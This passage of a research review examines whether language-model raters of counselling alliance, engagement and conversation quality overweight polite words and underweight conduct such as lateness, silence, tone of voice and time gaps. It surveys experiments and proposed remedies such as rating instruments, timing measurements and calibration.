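These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the scale's eight items partly for their correlations with the same measures. To check this, they repeatedly chose the items using two-thirds of the patients and tested the scale on the remaining third. The associations remained statistically significant. But the scale was better at distinguishing between patients than between one patient's good and bad sessions. For the patient-rated alliance, the coefficient was 0.167 between patients and 0.041 within them. A rater of single sessions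 would need to notice within-patient changes, such as when a usually engaged client withdraws.

A more basic gap is that Eberhardt and colleagues did not compare the scale with any measure of attendance. They compared it with measures of effort during and between sessions, but the underlying theory by Holdsworth and colleagues also includes attendance.

A transcript score seems unable to capture attendance by itself. A missed session produces no transcript, and averaging the sessions that took place treats a patient who missed half of them like one who came every week. The study also included only patients with at least four transcribed sessions, so it left out those who quit before then. Lateness is nearly as hard to capture. Assistants noted when each recorded conversation started and ended, but the researchers describe the model's input as what patient and therapist said, without times.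 A patient who arrived 20 minutes late would have a shorter transcript, but its wording might not show less engagement.

The only other evidence of attendance in the transcript is talk about it, such as an apology for missing last week. A model might use this, but it would then be judging attendance by the kind of words that CARE appears to have overvalued. The clinic's appointment records would be a better source. To measure engagement as Holdsworth and colleagues define it, someone could report attendance beside the transcript score or give the model the records along with the transcript.

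### Adding language analysis to an interviewer's judgement

An automatic score can also supplement the judgement of someone who took part in the conversation. Shi, Balazia and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis*, studied 106 video conversations in which 38 German inpatients with major depression talked to trained research assistants about whatever the patients chose. Afterwards, the patients rated from 0 to 100 whether they felt better, whether the conversation had been helpful, and whether it had been easy to share personal information. The research assistants guessed how the patients felt on the same three points.

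The researchers used a language model to turn each 30-second stretch of speech into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They then trained several statistical models to predict the patients' ratings from these lists, rather than prompting the language model for a score. They tested the statistical models only on patients who were not in the training data.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with patients' ratings | Average error (points out of 100) |
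|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | 0.365 | 15.7 |
| Language only, highest correlation | 0.286 | 16.7 |
| Interviewer averaged with a language model's prediction | 0.403 | 14.2 |
| Average rating for every session | none | 16.1 |

The interviewers guessed the patients' ratings better than the language models did here, whereas CARE followed clients' ratings more closely than their counsellors did. The interviewers were still only slightly closer to the patients' ratings than someone who always guessed the average. Their guesses were slightly lower on average than the patients' ratings (66.1 against 69.5), so these human raters had no positivity bias.

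Adding language analysis to the interviewers' judgements raised the correlation by only about 0.04. The researchers report a tiny p-value for this gain, but it comes from 40 reruns of the analysis on the same 106 conversations. The p-value shows that the gain didn't depend on how they divided up the data, but it doesn't show that the gain would appear with new patients.

Much of the fall in average error may have little to do with language. The interviewers' ratings varied too widely for how accurate they were, so averaging them with any cautious prediction would have brought them closer to the participants' own ratings. The published averages, spreads and correlation imply that averaging each interviewer's rating with a constant of 69.5 would have reduced the root mean squared error from about 20 points to about 18. Averaging with a constant can't raise a correlation, so the gain of 0.04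 in correlation is the better estimate of what the language contributed.

The interviewer's words predicted the patients' ratings better than the patients' own words did. Predictions from the interviewer's words alone correlated with the ratings at 0.298, and predictions from the patient's words alone at 0.192. With a different type of model, the figures were 0.285 and 0.079. Shi and colleagues suggest that what patients say depends heavily on their symptoms, their topic and how freely they usually talk, while the interviewer's words reflect how well the interviewer responded. The researchers used different patients for training and testing but don't mention doing the same for interviewers, so the models may also have learned to recognise popular interviewers.

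This fits the suspicion that a client's "sorry" and "thanks" reveal little about how the client feels, but it supports it only loosely, because the study considered everything patients said and didn't examine polite words separately. The study also measured how much information a trained model could extract from the words, not how much weight a prompted model such as GPT-4o gives them.

### What a correlation can show about words

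A score that correlates positively with participants' ratings contains relevant evidence, but the correlation does not show where that evidence came from. In the stranger conversations, for example, call length, wordless behaviour and language models all had some success predicting the same ratings.

Correlation is also a poor way to detect rare mistakes. Suppose that one client in 20 arrives late, and that late clients rate the session one standard deviation lower than others but talk just like everyone else. Suppose also that a model's reading of the words correlates at 0.50 with the clients' ratings, both among punctual clients and among late ones. If the model gave lateness the right weight, its correlation across all clients would be 0.53. If it ignored lateness, the correlation would be 0.49. A study of 25 people could not detect that difference, although the model that ignored lateness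 would be badly wrong about nearly every late client.

Researchers could learn more from the same data by examining the model's errors. They could first convert the model's scores into the best available predictions of the participants' ratings, which would remove any uniform bias. They could then check whether the predictions were more often too high in conversations with many polite words. If so, the model was giving polite words too much weight as evidence of what participants would report. None of these studies includes this analysis, though Lockwood and colleagues already have most of the data for it in their VADER scores.

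Even this analysis could miss the problem if polite speakers are also polite when they fill in questionnaires. One of the Swedish participants twice asked the robot to change the subject, then appealed to the researchers in the room, fidgeting and looking around. Afterwards the participant rated the conversation highly on every item. The experts, who had scored it low, suspected that the participant wanted to please the researchers. A model that ignored the fidgeting and gave a high score would have matched the participant's own rating.

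## Experiments that set words against tone, timing and conduct

An experiment can separate a model's response to words from its response to tone, timing or conduct by changing one and keeping the others the same. Researchers have done this often with tone of voice, sometimes with timing, and hardly ever with a client's conduct.

### Words against tone of voice

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) tested four audio language models, which take in sound as well as text. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 angry, happy, sad or neutral sentences, and three speech synthesisers read each one in all four tones. The tone matched the words in a quarter of the resulting 1,248 clips. The models were instructed to judge by tone alone and ignore what the words meant.

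The models mostly followed the words rather than the voice. When a sentence named its emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", their answers matched the words 80% to 100% of the time and the voice only 25% to 29%. A model that went entirely by the words would match the voice in 25% of clips, because that is how often the two agreed. Audio Flamingo 3 did this with one synthesiser's clips, so it was right exactly when the two agreed. When a sentence only implied its emotion, three of the models still followed the words 66% to 92% of the time.

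The artificial voices were not very expressive. Forty people who listened to a sample recognised the intended emotion in 39% of clips from the worst synthesiser and 62% from the best, compared with 71% for real recordings. But a small program trained to recognise emotion from sound was right about half the time, so the clips contained evidence of emotion that the language models did not use.

The LISTEN benchmark in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of real people. The clips whose words conflict with their delivery are sarcastic lines from television shows, and the correct answer is the emotion in the delivery. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last row gives the score for always naming the most common emotion.

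| Model | Matching: sound only | Matching: sound and transcript | Conflicting: sound only | Conflicting: sound and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 36.6 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 42.4 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Most common emotion | 26.5 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

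Every model beat the simple rule on matching clips. The models' scores look as good on conflicting clips, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the rule there by more than a fraction of a point. Its lead of 3.6 points could be due to chance, because this part of the benchmark has only 381 questions across all its versions.

The matching and conflicting clips also come from different recordings, so they differ in more than whether words and voice agree. Another part of LISTEN is better controlled. Actors read bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones, and the models heard them with or without a transcript. The transcript only repeated words the models could already hear, yet adding it lowered the accuracy of four of the five models. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.9% to 41.7%. The transcript apparently made most of the models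 rely less on the voice, even though the words carried no emotion.

### Heard but not used

A model that ignores tone of voice may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it but given it too little weight. The four models in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) answered 77% to 97% of questions correctly from sound alone, but favored the text when it contradicted the sound. This suggests that their main problem was giving the sound too little weight.

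Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, looked inside a model for the reason it favors text over voice. They first gave six models recordings with text that contradicted the voice, for example by describing a woman as a male speaker. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of these conflicts. In one model, Qwen2-Audio, a simple classifier could read the speaker's gender from the internal activity with 100% accuracy, but the text contributed about 18 times as much to the answer as the sound did. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the false statement as it wrote a free answer, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. They found no such effect when the model chose from a list of options, which is how a model rater fills in a questionnaire.

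*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four small open models. The researchers compared how the models did with a transcript, a recording, and a transcript with the tone described in words. In seven of 11 combinations of model and task, the model had the right information about tone internally but used it too little in its answer. When the task was to tell questions from statements by their intonation, the recording helped three of the models about a third as much as the written description did. The fourth, DeSTA2.5, answered "statement" for every clip unless it was given the description. Some failures did come from missing evidence, since Phi-4 lost much of the emotional tone before the signal reached the language model.

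The written description has an advantage in this comparison because it names the tone, so the model doesn't have to interpret it. Still, the comparison suggests that models use a cue more readily once someone has put it into words.

A model's rationale can hide this kind of failure. In one example from *DEAF* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between sound and text, a model received a happy voice with text that suggested anger. It wrote that the "intensity and sharpness in their voice" probably reflected the speaker's anger. With neutral text, it wrote that the speaker sounded calm. The model described a voice that fitted the text, much as CARE may have written rationales to fit scores it had already chosen.

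### A model that does use the voice

Some models do better. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 on emotional sentences read from a script. With a prompt that explained how to resolve conflicts between words and voice, the model's accuracy was 81.4% from the transcript alone and 90.7% when it also had the recording. Where words and voice disagreed most, the recording still raised accuracy from 78.7% to 85.1%. But on lines from the television series *Friends*, it lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 54.0%.

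Jing and Laban measured how much words and voice naturally disagreed in each clip, rather than creating conflicts between them. In all three of their collections, when GPT-audio had the recording, its odds of making an error rose by 15% to 25% with each standard deviation of disagreement. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because clips with more disagreement may be harder for other reasons. In one collection, errors rose about as much when the model had only the transcript.

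Adding the recording changed more than a third of the answers that another model, GLM-4-Voice, gave to the scripted sentences, but did not make them more accurate. Similarly, a rater that changed its scores whenever it heard a pause would be responding to conduct but might not understand it.

### Time between messages

Many models can read timestamps when someone asks them about time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed six models pairs of replies from a chatbot and asked which had taken longer to generate. In one version, the timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time. Two small models chose correctly in 27% and 48% of pairs, two large ones in 74% and 82.5%, and two models trained to reason at length in 98% and 99%.

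A model rating a conversation has a harder task than one asked directly about time, because it has to notice for itself that a gap in time matters to a question about something else. *Before You Continue* (2026) distinguishes between asking a model about time directly and checking whether time already mentioned in a conversation changes the model's advice.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models notice such gaps. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an assistant looks something up or makes a booking and the user later asks a related question. Each conversation had three versions with the same words but a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People judged whether the assistant should look again or answer from what it already knew. For instance, after a few hours it should check a share price again but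 not an airline's baggage rules.

The researchers compared the choices of 18 models with the clear human judgements, on a score where guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Stating the gap in words, such as "2 minutes passed", made no difference to most models and improved a few by at most 1% to 4%.

With timestamps, most of the models looked things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. A rater that lowered every score as soon as timestamps appeared would make the same mistake. Models that wrote out their reasoning quoted a timestamp in less than 4% of cases, which suggests that they seldom considered the time gap.

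Putting a cue into words therefore helped with tone but hardly at all with time. I suspect the difference depends on how much the model still has to interpret.

A description such as "happy voice" already interprets the sound, but with "2 minutes passed" the model has to work out what the delay means. The same is true of the line "10 minutes later" in the sleeping client's session.

Newer models may be better at recognising that time matters. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), users resumed a conversation after a long break without mentioning the current date. Once the date of the event under discussion had passed, four reasoning models checked a clock in 105 of 112 turns, though a fifth model never did. But checking the date after a month or more is easier than judging what ten minutes of silence indicates about a relationship, and none of these timing experiments had models score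 a relationship.

### Words and body language

*When Words and Bodies Disagree* (Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2026) tested whether a model can produce body language that departs from a speaker's words, which is a different skill from judging such behaviour in someone else. In each of 18 short scenes, the speaker had a reason for a mismatch, such as sarcasm or hidden distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the speaker's facial expression, gaze, head movements and tone of voice for the last line. The researchers varied how much information the model received, using four levels.

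| What the model received | Scenes with mismatched behaviour, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The last line only | 4 |
| The line and the earlier dialogue | 12 |
| The line, the dialogue and a description of the situation | 16 |
| All of this and the type of mismatch wanted | 18 |

In one scene, a speaker calls a play's opening night a complete disaster. When the context included the audience's standing ovation, the model chose a suppressed smile and a deadpan voice. But every scene called for a mismatch between words and delivery, so the study can't show whether more context would also have led the model to choose mismatches where none belonged.

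The researchers then animated some of the behaviours on a virtual character and showed people versions with the same words but different body language. When the words were positive, 43 of 49 viewers thought the speaker had a more positive attitude in the version with positive body language. When the words were critical, 46 of 49 thought this of the version with warm body language.

These viewers had to choose between two videos that differed only in body language. When 39 other people rated the speaker's positive emotion in each video separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, the words mattered as well. The speaker with positive words scored 2.81 with positive body language and 2.40 with negative, while the speaker with critical words scored 1.98 and 1.57. Body language thus changed the rating by about 0.4 points, and the change of scene and words changed it by about 0.8. The comparison is rough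 because the two scenes differed in other ways, but a model that gives words more weight than body language isn't necessarily departing from human judgement.

### Two explanations

When several channels are present, models may rely on the words. The speech experiments support this well for small open models and less well for GPT-audio. It might also help to explain why adding synthetic faces did little in the robot study. But it doesn't easily explain high scores like CARE's, because CARE received only text. The counsellor's unanswered "Are you still online?" and the client's "sorry" and "thanks" were all text, so a preference for text doesn't explain why a model would count the client's words and neglect the unanswered question.

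A broader version would be that models rely on what a line says and give too little weight to what it implies about the speaker. Written time gaps hardly changed models' choices, which fits this version, but no experiment here tests it on a client's conduct.

The other explanation is that models judge each turn separately and don't combine evidence across the exchange. On their own, "thanks" is friendly and "I guess so" is harmless, but a gradual withdrawal shows only over several turns. This fits CARE's second failure, in which early praise seems to have outweighed later disengagement. The speech benchmarks can't test this explanation because they use isolated utterances, with LISTEN's clips averaging 3.5 seconds.

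The body language study is the closest evidence, and it counts against the claim that models can't combine turns. Adding the earlier dialogue raised the number of mismatches from four to 12, so Claude evidently used other turns to interpret the last one. But the prompt had told it that words and behaviour may disagree. A model that answers 12 questionnaire items about a whole session gets no such hint, and it may not combine turns as thoroughly. Cheng and colleagues also found that models looked things up more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. Those models responded to the length of the whole conversation, when they should have responded to the time gaps.

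There is much more evidence that language models rely on text, but it comes from situations unlike CARE's. The idea that they judge conversations turn by turn fits CARE's situation better, but it has hardly been tested.

### Scoring the same transcript twice

The most direct test would be to score a transcript, change one behavioural cue and score it again. For example, a researcher could add the line "10 minutes later" to a session in which the client apologises for falling asleep. The change in score would show how much weight the model gives to the length of the wait. For comparison, the researcher should also test an irrelevant line of similar length, because any edit may move the score a little.

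The test is more informative if it also varies politeness. In half the versions, the client says "Sorry, I fell asleep" and thanks the counsellor for waiting. In the other half, the client says only "I fell asleep." The table gives invented average bond scores, from 1 to 5, for a model and for experts who read the same transcripts.

| Version | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, no time given | 4.2 | 3.6 |
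| Polite, "10 minutes later" | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Plain, no time given | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Plain, "10 minutes later" | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The time line lowers the model's score by 0.1 and the experts' by 0.3. Politeness raises the model's score by 0.5 and the experts' by 0.1. The model's scores are also 0.5 points too high on average across the four versions. The main advantage of the design is that this positivity bias does not affect the differences between versions.

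The model's score for the polite, late client is 0.8 points too high. The positivity bias accounts for 0.5 of this error, the excess weight on politeness for 0.2 and the low weight on lateness for 0.1. (The last two are half of the gaps between the model's and the experts' effects, because each version lies half an effect away from the average.) Attributing the whole error to missed lateness would overstate that failure eightfold. The pull towards the average score couldn't explain this pattern, because it would shrink both effects, and the model responds more strongly to politeness than the experts do.

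The test needs expert ratings for comparison because one late arrival is weak evidence of a poor relationship, so a model whose score doesn't move may be nearly right. Each expert should read only one version of a session, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose of the test, but this makes the experts' average less precise. Suppose the change in score between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the model and 1.0 for the experts. With 100 transcripts, the margin of error on the gap between their effects would be about 0.22 points, too wide to establish a gap of 0.2. With 400 transcripts, it would be about 0.11.

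Shortening replies takes more careful editing, because a full reply usually says more than a short one. "Yes, I want to avoid that" could become "Yes", which keeps the client's answer and removes only the effort. The position of the short replies could then test whether the model judges turn by turn. In one version, the client gives one-word replies in the first half and full ones in the second, like someone warming up. Another reverses the order, like someone withdrawing. Experts might give these versions 3.6 and 3.0 (again invented numbers), while a model that averaged its judgments of the turns would give both 3.7. If the model scored the withdrawing client lower, it might only be giving more weight to the last lines it read. A third version, with the short replies in the middle, would help check for this.

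An average can also hide differences between transcripts. A one-point fall on one of the four bond items lowers the bond score by 0.25. If this happened in 40% of transcripts and nothing changed in the rest, the average would fall by only 0.1. Scores may also rise in some transcripts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model judged 493 pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply written to meet a criterion and one written to violate it. The model's verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of the pairs, in the wrong direction for 17.8%, and not at all for the rest.

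Nobody appears to have published an experiment that sets words against tone, timing and conduct to test scores of alliance, rapport or engagement. *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) provides part of the method, a rating prompt that gives the delay in parentheses with each of a chatbot's messages. The closest experiment is a check on a model judge in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which kept the words of spoken conversations the same and moved one speaker's timestamps a second earlier or later. The judge preferred the original timing to both alternatives and reacted more strongly to early replies than to late ones.

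That judge was given the two versions side by side, and they differed only in timing. A model that scores counselling sessions is given one version, with many other things to base a score on, so it could miss a ten-minute gap that it would detect immediately in a direct comparison.

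## Tests of ways to make models weigh conduct

Researchers have mostly tested remedies by measuring whether the models' scores move closer to people's ratings on average. A model can improve on that measure and still score late or silent clients as it did before.

### Training on experts' reasons

CARE was itself an attempt to fix this problem. The two counselling experts who worked on its training data wanted each rationale to combine an analysis of the whole session with the exchanges that had probably influenced the client. They hoped this would avoid overemphasising isolated turns, but CARE later made a similar mistake with the client who felt a bit better. To measure what the 9,516 rationales contributed, Li and colleagues trained two models with and without them.

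| Model and training data | Correlation: goal | Correlation: task | Correlation: bond | Squared error: goal | Squared error: task | Squared error: bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores and rationales (CARE) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores only | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
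| Qwen2.5-7B, scores and rationales | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.37 |

The rationales helped on every measure. The gains in correlation were small compared with how much the results varied between the five parts of the data, but both models improved, which is reassuring.

CARE's biggest apparent success, the fall in bond error from 0.92 to 0.70, probably has little to do with reading sessions better. Perfectly scaled bond scores would have an error of about 0.68 at a correlation of 0.44 and about 0.66 at 0.46. Better ordering therefore explains only about 0.02 of the fall, and the other 0.20 comes from scores whose average and spread suit the clients' ratings better. For goal, better ordering could explain about two-thirds of the improvement.

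Both published failures occurred after this training, so the rationales did not prevent them. We don't know whether the rationales made the errors smaller or larger, because Li and colleagues don't report the scores-only model's predictions for those sessions.

The rationales may have contained little about conduct. One printed example explains a low task rating by quoting a client who still didn't know what to do and thought the session "not worth the cost". A model could learn from this example to give weight to complaints but not to silences. The words most typical of bond rationales were "support", "care", "express", "feeling" and "understand". But the list includes only words that distinguish bond rationales from the others, so it would leave out a word such as "late" if it appeared equally often in all three kinds of rationale.

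### Reasons written to fit a known answer

CARE may have learned to excuse lateness because GPT-4o was given the client's score when it drafted each rationale. Each draft had to fit the score, and most clients rated the bond highly, so CARE probably learned from more drafts that excused lateness than drafts that criticised it. Its rationale for the sleeping client seems similarly forgiving. This explanation is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't report how the rationales dealt with lateness. If most late clients really were content, excusing lateness would be right on average.

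Research on criminal sentencing gives some support to the worry. In *JPO* (2026), a "teacher" model that knew the court's judgment wrote the reasoning used to train a second model. Early versions of the teacher argued backwards from the judgment. The researchers then told it to reason forwards from the facts and retrained the second model, leaving everything else the same. The second model predicted sentences better, and its answers responded more reliably to changes in decisive facts.

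To test this, legal experts edited one fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs. The finished model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a model with only ordinary fine-tuning and 43% for one with neither. The finished model also had advantages other than forward reasoning, so the prompt doesn't account for the whole gap.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Student, Many Teachers* that a teacher model shown the answer justifies it instead of working it out, and that the student model learns this habit. In their experiments, training with such a teacher raised a small model's accuracy on science questions only from 29.3% to 30.3%. However, the teacher's predictions were almost the same as the student's, which could explain the small gain even if the student hadn't learned the habit.

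There is also evidence on the other side. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared models' explanations of how persuasive images were, written with and without the correct label, and found them about 92% similar in meaning. But the comparison included only cases where the model would have chosen the correct label anyway. GPT-4o's own bond scores followed the clients' only loosely, so it must often have been justifying scores it would not have given.

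As a simple precaution, an expert could mark late arrivals, silences and unanswered questions before seeing the client's score. The expert could still explain the score afterward, but knowing it would not affect which conduct they marked.

### Questions from a rating instrument

Another remedy is to ask the model about particular features of a conversation, as Lee and colleagues did with their list of rupture markers. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) compared specific questions with general ones. It used 195 role-played conversations from one German university: 57 about a tick bite, 53 about vaccinating a baby and 85 between a teacher and a parent. An expert had given the student playing the doctor or teacher an overall mark from 1 to 5.

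Small language models read each transcript and rated the student on several qualities. A statistical model then predicted the student's mark from these ratings. It learned from two of the collections and predicted the marks in the third, so it never trained on the kind of conversation it was tested on.

| What the prediction used | Rank correlation with experts' marks |
|---|---|
| One model, five general qualities such as empathy and clarity | 0.321 |
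| The same model, eight qualities from the experts' instruments | 0.414 |
| The same eight, with the instruments' descriptions of each score | 0.418 |
| Four sets of model ratings combined | 0.523 |
| The four sets plus measures of voice, face and gaze | 0.533 |

The qualities the researchers asked about mattered much more than how closely they quoted the instruments. The eight qualities included active listening, putting the other person's feelings into words and keeping the conversation coherent. Adding the descriptions of each score raised the correlation by only 0.004, which is within the random variation between runs.

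Some of the most useful questions were about the course of the conversation. Answers to one of them, whether the conversation had gone through all the expected stages from the opening to a decision and a proper ending, had an average correlation of 0.39 with the experts' marks. Correlations for an empathy question taken almost directly from an instrument ranged from −0.05 to 0.23, although a simpler empathy question did better. In counselling, one could similarly ask whether the session reached an ending and whether the client answered the counsellor's last question. These questions would direct a model to the end of the sleeping client's session.

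The study doesn't show that such questions would fix CARE's problem, because the models rated the professional and not the client. Hallmen and André also had to drop the instrument's question about non-verbal behaviour, because transcripts don't record it. Separate measures of voice, face and gaze raised the correlation by 0.011, but the margin of error (−0.019 to 0.040) includes zero. A larger set of measures, including response delays and interruptions, did slightly worse than the transcripts alone. But the conversations were role-plays of about seven to ten minutes, which left little time for a long absence.

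The predictions were also poor for the worst conversations. The average prediction was 3.28 for students the experts marked 2 and 3.94 for those they marked 5. Only two conversations were marked 1, and their average prediction was 3.52.

Correcting the transcripts helped more than adding non-verbal measures. In the vaccination conversations, software had assigned 16.1% of the segments to the wrong speaker. Fixing these errors raised the correlation for those conversations from 0.402 to 0.486. Detecting withdrawal requires correct speaker labels, because they show which of the two speakers has gone quiet.

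Hallmen and André also show that a small test of a prompt can be misleading. When they told one model to use the whole scale, the correlation for coherence rose from 0.35 to 0.53 in 30 conversations. In all 195 conversations, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.39, and the correlation for putting feelings into words fell.

### Giving the model measurements of conduct

Measuring the conduct and putting the results in the prompt is a more direct remedy than asking better questions, which can't help when the model never receives the cue.

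*Speech-Based Quality Analysis in COA Administration*, a 2025 conference poster by Efstathiadis, Worthington and Abbas, describes a system that gives feedback on the interviews used to measure depression in drug trials. Software measures the interviewer's pauses, interruptions, filler words and departures from the script. A language model receives these measurements with the transcript and writes the feedback. To test the system, a trained interviewer questioned a healthy volunteer four times, once each in a textbook, disorganised, rushed and friendly style. The feedback fitted the styles. For example, it described the interviewer as impatient in the rushed interview and warned that they might be too sympathetic in the friendly one.

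The researchers don't report what the model wrote from the transcript alone, so the measurements may have contributed nothing to this result. In the printed feedback, the evidence for "impatient" is a skipped topic, and the evidence for "too sympathetic" is phrases such as "good job", both of which are visible in the words. The test also used only four staged interviews, all three researchers worked for a company called Brooklyn Health, and the system judges the interviewer, not the patient.

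Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, ran a more careful experiment on how to present pauses. It used 130 recordings of people speaking English as a second language, each scored for fluency by about 80 trained raters. A DeepSeek model scored the transcripts with the pauses presented in three ways. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.774 when the prompt summarised the pauses in a few statistics, 0.705 when it showed each pause where it occurred, and 0.687 when it also explained which pauses mattered most. These differences could be due to chance. Uehara didn't test a prompt without pauses, so the experiment doesn't show whether including them helped.

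A simple formula that used no language model did about as well. It combined four measures of timing with the speech recogniser's confidence in the words, and its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.764. Combining the formula with the model's score gave a correlation of 0.818. The model used only about six different scores, so many speakers tied, and the formula separated them.

A counselling platform could do the same by calculating delays itself and combining them with the model's score, instead of relying on the model to interpret time stamps. The gain would probably be smaller, because one late arrival is only weak evidence about a relationship, whereas pauses are part of what people mean by fluency.

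### Judging engagement from actions alone

Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, had a language model judge students' engagement without using their words. They filmed 11 students in three lectures and divided the video into 455 two-minute clips, each showing one student. A vision model labelled each three-second stretch with one of 13 actions, such as listening, typing or playing with a phone. A small language model, Gemma-2-9B, received the list of actions with their times, along with what most of the student's classmates were doing, and decided whether the student was engaged. Experts had judged the student engaged in 400 clips and disengaged in 55. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

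| What Gemma received | Disengaged clips it found, out of 55 | Engaged clips it wrongly flagged, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in order, with classmates' actions | 29 | 27 |
| Actions in order, without classmates' actions | 34 | 43 |
| Total time spent on each action | 19 | 24 |
| Actions in order, labelled by hand, with classmates' actions | 38 | 19 |

Gemma found 29 of the disengaged clips when given the sequence of actions, but only 19 when given just the totals. A student who checks a phone every few seconds is probably less engaged than one who uses it once for the same total time. A count of short replies in a counselling session would also leave out how they were spread over time.

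Even with labels made by hand, Gemma missed 17 of the 55 disengaged clips. Some of the students were daydreaming but looked attentive enough for the annotators to label them as listening, so the labels contained no evidence of their disengagement.

Of these remedies, this one deals most directly with behavioural cues. But the model's input contained no words that could conflict with the actions, so the study doesn't show how the model would handle a client who says "thanks" and then disappears.

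### Calibration

Calibration adjusts the scores and leaves the model as it is. Züfle and colleagues developed a method for the conversations between strangers, using the formula

calibrated score = a + b × score

The researchers chose 32 of the conversations as an anchor set. Anyone with a new model can have it score these 32 and compare the results with the participants' own ratings. Multiplying the model's scores by b, the standard deviation of the participants' ratings divided by that of the model's scores, makes the spreads equal. Adding a then makes the averages equal. The same a and b apply to every conversation the model scores afterwards.

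The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how closely the distribution of scores resembled the participants'. This is roughly how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. With the 32 conversations, the distance fell from 0.69 to 0.48, or to 0.41 with a more complicated way of choosing a and b. But the distance ignores which conversation received which score, so a rater who assigned the participants' own ratings to conversations at random would have a distance of zero.

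If b is positive, calibration never changes the ranking, so it can't correct the rank of a misread session. In the invented example of five clients, Rater B gave 4.5 to the session in which the client was late, while the client gave it 1.0. Adjusting Rater B's five scores to match the average and spread of the clients' scores would lower the 4.5 to about 3.0. That would still be two points too high, and higher than the adjusted scores for sessions 2 and 3, whose clients were happier. Session 2's score would fall to 1.0, although its client gave 2.0.

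Matching the spread can also make individual scores less accurate. If a model's scores correlate at *r* with people's ratings and have the same average and spread, their mean squared error is 2(1 − *r*) times the variance of the ratings. The highest correlation for any of these models was 0.32, which gives an error of 1.36 times the variance. Giving every conversation the average rating would be more accurate, with an error equal to the variance. A smaller b would reduce the error, but Züfle and colleagues wanted to make different models' scores comparable.

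The method works well for that purpose. Applying it to the 200 airline calls reduced the average distance between different models' overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. But the models were no better at telling which of two calls had gone better. The best model agreed with the human judges on how well the agent did the task in 64.7% of pairs, while the judges agreed with one another in 84.2%.

### The risk of overcorrection

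A model that learns to give weight to lateness and short answers may penalise people who have innocent reasons for them. Abdelkawy and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried their method on clips from a second course. With action labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma flagged 36 of the 40 disengaged clips but also 28 of the 73 engaged ones. With labels from the researchers' own vision model, it flagged 26 of the disengaged clips and five of the engaged ones.

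Comparing students with their classmates can also lead a model to misjudge them. The researchers illustrate their method with a student who keeps typing on a laptop while the students nearby are not taking notes. The model labels the student disengaged. The student may be browsing the web, but may also be the only one taking notes.

Even a penalty in the right direction can make predictions less accurate if it is too large. In the earlier invented example, one client in five had a weak alliance, and a single late arrival raised the chance of a weak alliance to 33%. Suppose clients with a strong alliance rate the bond 4.4 and those with a weak one rate it 2.4, so that the average is 4.0. The best estimate for a late client is then about 3.7. A model that ignored lateness and predicted 4.0 would have a mean squared error of 0.96 for late clients. A model that subtracted a whole point and predicted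 3.0 would have an error of 1.43.

Such penalties would hurt some groups more than others. Pauses, for example, can be a symptom of illness. Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the Lines*, had language models rate dementia and depression from interviews with 154 German speakers, most of them elderly. Automatic transcripts that gave the length of each pause produced better dementia ratings than human transcripts did. For one model, the average error on a scale from 0 to 4 fell from 1.29 to 1.17. Depression ratings hardly changed. The human transcripts also marked pauses, but in a different way, so the comparison isn't clean. But if long pauses help identify dementia, a rater that treats them as a lack of interest will mark down people who have it.

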